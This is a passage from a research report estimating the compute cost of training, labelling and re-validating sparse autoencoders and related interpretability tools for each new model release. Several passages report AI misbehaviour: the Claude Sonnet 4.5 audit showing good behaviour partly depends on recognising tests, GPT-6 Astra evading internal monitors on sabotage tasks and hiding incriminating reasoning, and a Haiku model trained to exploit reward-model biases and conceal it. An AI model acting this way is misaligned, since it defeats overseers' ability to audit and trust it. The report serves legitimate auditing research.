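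Some researchers let a language model test its description of a latent on new text and then revise it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that this takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent, and costs 34 times as much as a single description. The table scales the published prices to 30 million latents.

| Method | Price per latent | 30 million latents |
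|---|---|---|
| One description, GPT-4o mini | $0.00016 | $4,800 |
| Description and five-passage test, GPT-4o mini | $0.00029 | $8,600 |
| Description and five-passage test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0059 | $178,000 |
| Repeated revision, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $180,000 |
| Description and 200-passage test | $0.093 | $2.8 million |
| Repeated revision, frontier models | under $0.13 | under $3.9 million |

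Training Gemma Scope at one sparsity level, a suite of about this size, takes about 7,100 H100-hours, or $14,000 to $29,000 at the rental prices assumed earlier (calculated). The cheapest labels cost less than training, while the 200-passage test costs roughly 100 to 200 times as much as training. Labelling all five sparsity levels would multiply both costs by five.

For a suite trained as briefly as Qwen-Scope, even the cheapest labels cost more than the training. Labeling the 4.7 million latents in the SAEs for Qwen3-8B would cost about $750 at the lowest price, compared with $130 to $260 for training them. Language model prices have changed since 2024, but the cost still depends heavily on which model writes the labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost of describing one GPT-2 suite at $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o.

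A developer can avoid most of this expense by labelling latents only when they turn up in an investigation. This works for studying a particular behaviour, but less well for searching a whole suite for signs of deception.

Labelling rare latents also takes more text. To find ten examples of a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, a developer has to search about 100 million tokens. Running Gemma 2 9B and the encoders of 126 SAEs over that much text takes about eight H100-hours (calculated), which is relatively little compute. SAEBench's labelling test uses only 2 million tokens by default, which would usually contain no examples of such a latent.

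### A high label score can be misleading

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. Most of the passages with an active latent were 17 tokens long and centred on the token where it fired most strongly. The wrongly marked passages almost never had a mark on that central token. A rule that ignores the descriptions and accepts any passage whose ninth (central) token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 GPT-2 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

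Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. With randomly placed marks in the wrong examples, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models' accuracy. A rule that only counts marks doesn't depend on where they fall and still reaches 0.969.

A high score on such a test is weak evidence for a description, because it's possible to get one without the description. The descriptions may still be right, and the language models rarely followed the position of the mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can reach without reading the description, and checking that a scorer does worse with shuffled descriptions. On ordinary passages cut at random positions, one commercial scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations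 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Scoring with shuffled descriptions doubles the compute needed for testing, but a sample of a few hundred latents should be enough.

Some latents also don't suit this kind of label. EleutherAI describes one that fired on miscellaneous function words and punctuation. The examples seemed unrelated until EleutherAI also gave the labelling model the words that the latent made more likely, such as "her" and "she". For steering, a developer needs to know that effect on the output.

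### Finding the old latents again

Suppose a developer has a list of 20 latents from the old model that matter for safety. The developer has to match them to new latents by what they respond to, because their index numbers and directions don't carry over to the new model. One way is to run both models on the same text and look for new latents that fire in the same places as the old ones. For 10 million tokens and two models the size of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs at all 126 sites of the new model, this takes about an hour on one H100 (calculated). If the models split text into tokens differently, the developer also has to line up the tokens.

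An old latent may have no match in the new dictionary. Retraining with a new random seed left only about 30% of latents shared in Paulo and Belrose's test on Llama 3 8B, and changing the model can only add to the differences. Delisle and Tan found that 44% to 68% were shared in their smaller SAEs, but they used a looser test that compared only the decoder directions. A finding that involves several latents is at greater risk. If 60% of latents recur independently, all five latents in a particular set recur only 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

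The latents that researchers pick out as important may be the least likely to recur. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The cause is again PC1, a direction that an SAE can build from many combinations of latents. Each training run produces its own combination, and removing one latent from it hurts the model's predictions a lot, so that latent looks important.

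The effect depends on the model. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where PC1 dominates less, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred. For the affected models, excluding the latents that point partly along PC1 (at most 4% of those in use) raised the figure to 77.5% or more without retraining. This step is easy to add before listing important latents.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the training method to make SAEs more consistent. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder estimates all the latent values in one step. The new method instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation to find the best latent values for the current directions, then updates the directions. Across four vision and language settings, the directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE, and the latent values were 35.9% more consistent. The gain over the best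 of the six is necessarily smaller.

The method also needs more compute. Each step of the inner optimisation multiplies by the dictionary twice, which takes about $4nM$ FLOP with dense multiplication. Three steps take as much compute as one training step of an ordinary SAE (arithmetic), and the solver takes many steps. The extra compute could still be acceptable for a suite that takes 0.01% of pretraining compute. But more consistent training on one model doesn't by itself match its latents to those of the next model.

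It therefore makes sense to store old findings in a form that doesn't depend on the dictionary. A developer can keep the passages on which a latent fired, similar passages on which it didn't, and the effect of steering with it, then look for a latent or group of latents in the new model that behaves the same way.

### Repeating the causal tests

The new model may use a matching latent differently, so the developer has to turn it up (steering) or set it to zero (ablation) and observe the effect.

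Steering each of the 20 latents above at five strengths on 100 prompts produces 10,000 answers, or 2 million tokens at 200 tokens per answer. Even at 5% utilisation, Gemma 2 9B would generate these in about 12 minutes on an H100. Someone then has to judge the answers, or have a language model judge them and check a sample.

Delisle and Tan used about 33,000 tokens for their ranking. Ablating each of 131,072 latents at a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B on that many tokens would take about 22 H100-hours, nearly as long as training the SAE (calculated). Skipping the passages on which a latent is inactive should save most of this time.

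Researchers often avoid running every intervention by using attribution graphs, which estimate from derivatives how a change in one latent affects latents in later layers. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested a simple version on pairs of TopK SAEs in neighbouring layers. This version assumes that the same latents stay active after an intervention. But on five public pairs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change.

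Li tried to fix this by applying the predicted changes to all the scores and then choosing the top latents again. On one pair from Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted latent values fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give 1. But the corrected values were worse at predicting changes in the model's choice of verb form. Li attributes this to the latents that switch, which together change the activation more than the model itself does. In the cases Li timed, rerunning the model with the intervention was also faster than using the corrected graph.

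When Li transferred a graph between SAEs with different seeds, much of it disappeared if each SAE kept only its own active latents. Most of the missing part was in latents just below the cutoff. So a new model may still compute a circuit that seems to be missing, with some of the latents falling just short of being active. The developer should check those latents before concluding that the circuit has gone.

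These experiments used Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The problem was also much smaller for a ReLU SAE, which doesn't fix the number of active latents. Latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change there. It's unclear how far the results apply to the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic uses for its graphs. Until someone tests that, the safest way to repeat a circuit result is to use the new graph to choose interventions, then run each important one on the model itself.

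## Can this be done for every release?

A large developer has enough compute to check every release with dictionaries and to train a full suite after every new pretraining run. Training an SAE at every site of the hypothetical 387-billion-parameter frontier model would take about eight days on 1,000 H100s. Updating SAEs at a few layers after new post-training would take about 290 H100-hours. It is less clear that the results justify the cost, because simpler methods have beaten SAEs on several tasks and people have to repeat much of the analysis for each model.

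### How often do models change?

The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document that describes the model's safety tests, shows how quickly releases can follow one another. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card on 22 September. A week later it added dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots need no new dictionaries if Astra's weights stay the same. OpenAI doesn't state in the log whether Sol and Luna came from new pretraining runs, which would make a large difference to the compute their dictionaries need.

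Anthropic replaced its Sonnet model twice in nine months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Sonnet 4.6 followed, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June 2026.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. This median may shift a little, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new method for calculating the index from 4 November 2026.

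Seven weeks is a reasonable deadline for outside researchers who want to study the best model before another overtakes it. It is less useful for planning any one developer's schedule, because the lead can pass between companies and a model may stay in use long after it is overtaken. A developer that wants to use dictionaries in a safety check has to finish training them before it releases the model.

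### How long have public suites taken?

Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, and McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. Alibaba Cloud's suite for the Qwen models dates from April 2026. The table compares these dates and Llama Scope's with the models' release dates.

| Model | Model released | Suite released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month |
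| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3, four larger sizes | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Gemma 3 270M | August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 2026 | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |

Compute explains little of these delays. By the earlier estimate, one machine with eight H100s could train all of Qwen-Scope in about 54 hours, yet the suite came out two months after Qwen3.5 and a year after Qwen3. Gemma Scope took about 80 times as much compute but came out only a month after Gemma 2 9B. Google released Gemma 2 2B and its SAEs on the same day, so the team must have trained the SAEs before the model was public.

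Training also can't account for most of the nine months for Gemma 3. If each dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens, the ones that cover every layer would take about 95,000 H100-hours, or four days on 1,000 GPUs (calculated). The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the announcement, but it cites a paper from October, so the team was still editing it after that date. McDougall and colleagues report that the multi-layer dictionaries made the engineering harder than for the first suite. A public release also needs documentation and demonstrations, and the team may have started late or had other priorities.

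The delays are therefore upper limits on how long a suite takes to make. They are even less informative about a closed model, because its developer can use a dictionary internally as soon as it works.

Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because they can't start until the weights are public, and they can't start at all on closed models. They also usually lack the pretraining data, whereas Google and Alibaba both used their own to train dictionaries. Researchers outside Meta still produced Llama Scope (He et al.), a broad suite of dictionaries, in three months.

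An outsider can train a narrow suite with much less compute. The 64 SAEs in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* needed about 13 H100-hours by the earlier estimate, including the pass through the model. They leave 6% to 23% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. In their developer's test with a small draft model, hiding 1,000 code-related latents cut the large model's acceptance of the draft model's guesses by 18.3%, while hiding random ones had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the SAEs are useful, but only for this one use on code.

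### What laboratories do before release

Anthropic has used SAEs in its pre-release checks since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the most detailed account is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. During safety tests, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well only because it had recognized the tests.

The team first picked out four SAE latents that had become more active on such tests over the course of training, including one for fake or suspicious content and one for fictional content. It added six latents found by other means and four vectors made from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario." with "The following is a real scenario." The team then suppressed each of these 14 directions in turn and observed how the model behaved.

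In 100 scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the unmodified model remarked on the test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks rarer, and suppressing some directions also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without any suppression. Suppressing ten random latents with the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour probably isn't just a result of damage to the model. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

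Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot of the same model, where the same kind of suppression led to much more misbehaviour, in some cases more than in Sonnet 4. If results change this much within one model's training, a developer can't assume they carry over to the next model. The team also tuned the steering strengths manually and ad hoc, and needed a lower strength for longer conversations than for single scenarios.

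Anthropic recommends in the card that audits of this kind become a standard part of safety testing before frontier releases, and it has continued to do them. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also has a section on white-box analyses, which examine the model's internals.

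Anthropic seems to manage with far less than a full suite. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained the SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training. For the hypothetical frontier model, training a similar SAE with 600,000 latents on 8 billion tokens would take about 2,900 H100-hours, four fifths of them for running the model (calculated).

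OpenAI's overview of the Astra card describes a different approach, based on behavioural tests and on monitors that read everything the model does, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). But Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to do certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI writes that these results make it more important to develop ways of auditing a model beyond its chain of thought. Dictionaries are one candidate if they work well enough.

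### Do dictionaries find enough to justify the cost?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published mostly negative results on SAEs. They chose a practical task on which SAEs ought to help, detecting users' harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of probe at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B: a linear probe, which uses all 3,584 numbers in an activation, and an SAE probe, which uses only one or a few latents. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data, because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not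 seen.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had lost some relevant information that a better choice of latents could not recover.

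The SAEs did help clean the data. They revealed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, supports their view, reporting that simple methods found similar flaws in datasets. It also reports that adding SAE probes to a collection of standard ones gave no consistent improvement.

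These results and similar ones from other groups led the team to deprioritize fundamental SAE research. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. A later test also raised doubts about SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known directions and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those directions. This figure doesn't transfer directly to language models, whose true directions are unknown and may be easier or harder to recover.

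Nine months after the negative results, the same team released Gemma Scope 2. All six people who wrote its technical paper had also signed the March post. The release is fairly consistent with that post, in which they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour. In the later paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs but interested in circuits and in debugging strange behaviour. They list finding tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines as an open problem. An open suite also takes little compute per user because many outside researchers can share it, whereas a suite for a closed model serves only the developer's own staff.

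The best argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect the property it detects. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a comparison across training found the latent for fake or suspicious content, and suppressing it had some of the strongest effects. But the prompt pair about fictional and real scenarios also had strong effects, and it needed no SAE. So the SAE mainly helped by suggesting where to look, which is much less useful when investigators already have a good hypothesis.

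### A test of the argument for unsupervised methods

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested SAEs on this kind of open-ended search and compared them with a new method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate reconstruction:

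$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The descriptions stay readable mainly because both models first practise on text summaries written by another language model.

The target in the test was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training data included invented research documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to discover that the target knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

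Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without any access to the target's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not a latent for the idea connecting those habits.

The comparison favored the NLA, which started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained the knowledge from the invented documents, while the SAE learned only from generic text. A developer would have the same advantage when auditing its own model, so the comparison is fair as a practical test. But it covers a single target, and NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they usually found the documents with a plain text search and gained nothing from the NLA.

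The most important detail for retraining is the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents solved this task with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. So even a newly trained SAE can miss what auditors are looking for if its training text is generic. But adding relevant text doesn't always help. Smith and colleagues mixed the prompts from their probing task into the SAE's fine-tuning data and saw no significant improvement.

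NLAs have also been useful on real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a possible native speaker of that language. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned a possible test in more than 5% of cases. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain invented details, so the team looks for repeated themes and checks them with other methods.

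### What the alternatives cost

Linear probes take almost no compute to refit. If Smith and colleagues' prompts average 500 tokens, running Gemma 2 9B over all 8,910 of them, including the validation set, takes under three minutes on an H100. For the hypothetical frontier model, it takes about two hours (both calculated). Fitting the probe adds a negligible amount of compute, since it has one weight for each number in the activation. The labelled prompts can be reused for each new model, unlike labels for latents. If a probe needs examples of the model's own answers, the developer has to generate those again.

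NLAs take much more compute than SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, excluding the initial training on summaries. It raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. By the counting rules, training an SAE with 262,144 latents on 8 billion tokens at one layer of the same model takes about 240 H100-hours, including the model's forward pass. The NLA took more than twice as much, although it needs no separate labelling afterwards.

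The difference is larger when people use the tools. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE can process every token of millions of conversations. A sensible approach would be to scan widely with probes and SAEs, then use an NLA on passages that look suspicious.

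An NLA is also specific to one model, because both halves start as copies of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model that differ only in fine-tuning, but say they didn't study this carefully. After a new pretraining run, the developer would have to train a new NLA.

### A tiered regime

A developer can save most of the compute by matching the amount of retraining to the kind of release. The table estimates the savings for the hypothetical frontier model. Every SAE has 600,000 latents. The four-layer sets are trained on the residual stream, and the full suite has an SAE at each of three sites in all 120 layers, at one sparsity level. The H100-hours assume 50% utilisation, or 5% for text generation, and the prices assume $2 to $4 per H100-hour.

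| Release | Work on dictionaries | H100-hours | Rental price | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product, same weights | None | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| New post-training | Test SAEs at four layers and fine-tune them on 100 million tokens | 290 | $600–1,200 | 0.0007% |
| Minor model, new pretraining | Train SAEs at four layers on 8 billion tokens | 5,100 | $10,000–20,000 | 0.013% |
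| New flagship, new pretraining | Train a full suite of 360 SAEs on 8 billion tokens | 195,000 | $390,000–780,000 | 0.5% |

Most of the 290 hours needed after new post-training are spent generating half of the 100 million tokens with the model. A developer may already have suitable answers from post-training, and reusing them would bring the total below 80 hours. Fine-tuning seems good enough here, since Smith and colleagues found no systematic difference on their probing task between fine-tuned chat SAEs and those trained from scratch.

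The table assumes the minor model is the same size as the flagship, so the real figure would normally be lower. Running the language model takes more than half of the 5,100 hours. The four layers could be chosen as in Gemma Scope 2, where the extra SAEs are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

Refitting 100 probes would add about 190 H100-hours to each release with new weights. Training an NLA at one layer would add about 8,300 H100-hours. That figure is a rough guess from the Gemma run, and it assumes that compute grows in proportion to the model's parameters.

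If a developer released one new flagship, two minor models and eight post-training updates in a year, the dictionaries and probes would take about 210,000 H100-hours. Training a full suite for all 11 releases would take 2.1 million H100-hours, or 5.5% of the compute used to pretrain one flagship.

The developer can avoid delaying the flagship by training the full suite on the base model while post-training is under way, then fine-tuning the most useful SAEs on a late snapshot and testing them on the final model. With about 1,000 H100s, it could train 120 SAEs at a time on eight GPUs each, in three rounds of just under three days. Running the language model again for each round adds about 7,000 H100-hours but avoids storing 94 petabytes of activations. The developer can then use the time left before release for labelling and experiments, which are harder to speed up with more GPUs.

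Some releases need more work than their row in the table suggests. If post-training has changed the weights unusually much, or the old SAEs leave much more of the variance unexplained than they did on the old model, the developer should train new ones at the affected layers. A large gain in dangerous capabilities is another reason to do more, even without a new pretraining run. But capability isn't a sufficient guide. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't advance its capability frontier, but that its alignment risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. A developer in that position could start with the four-layer set and train SAEs at more layers if the audit finds something the developer can't explain.
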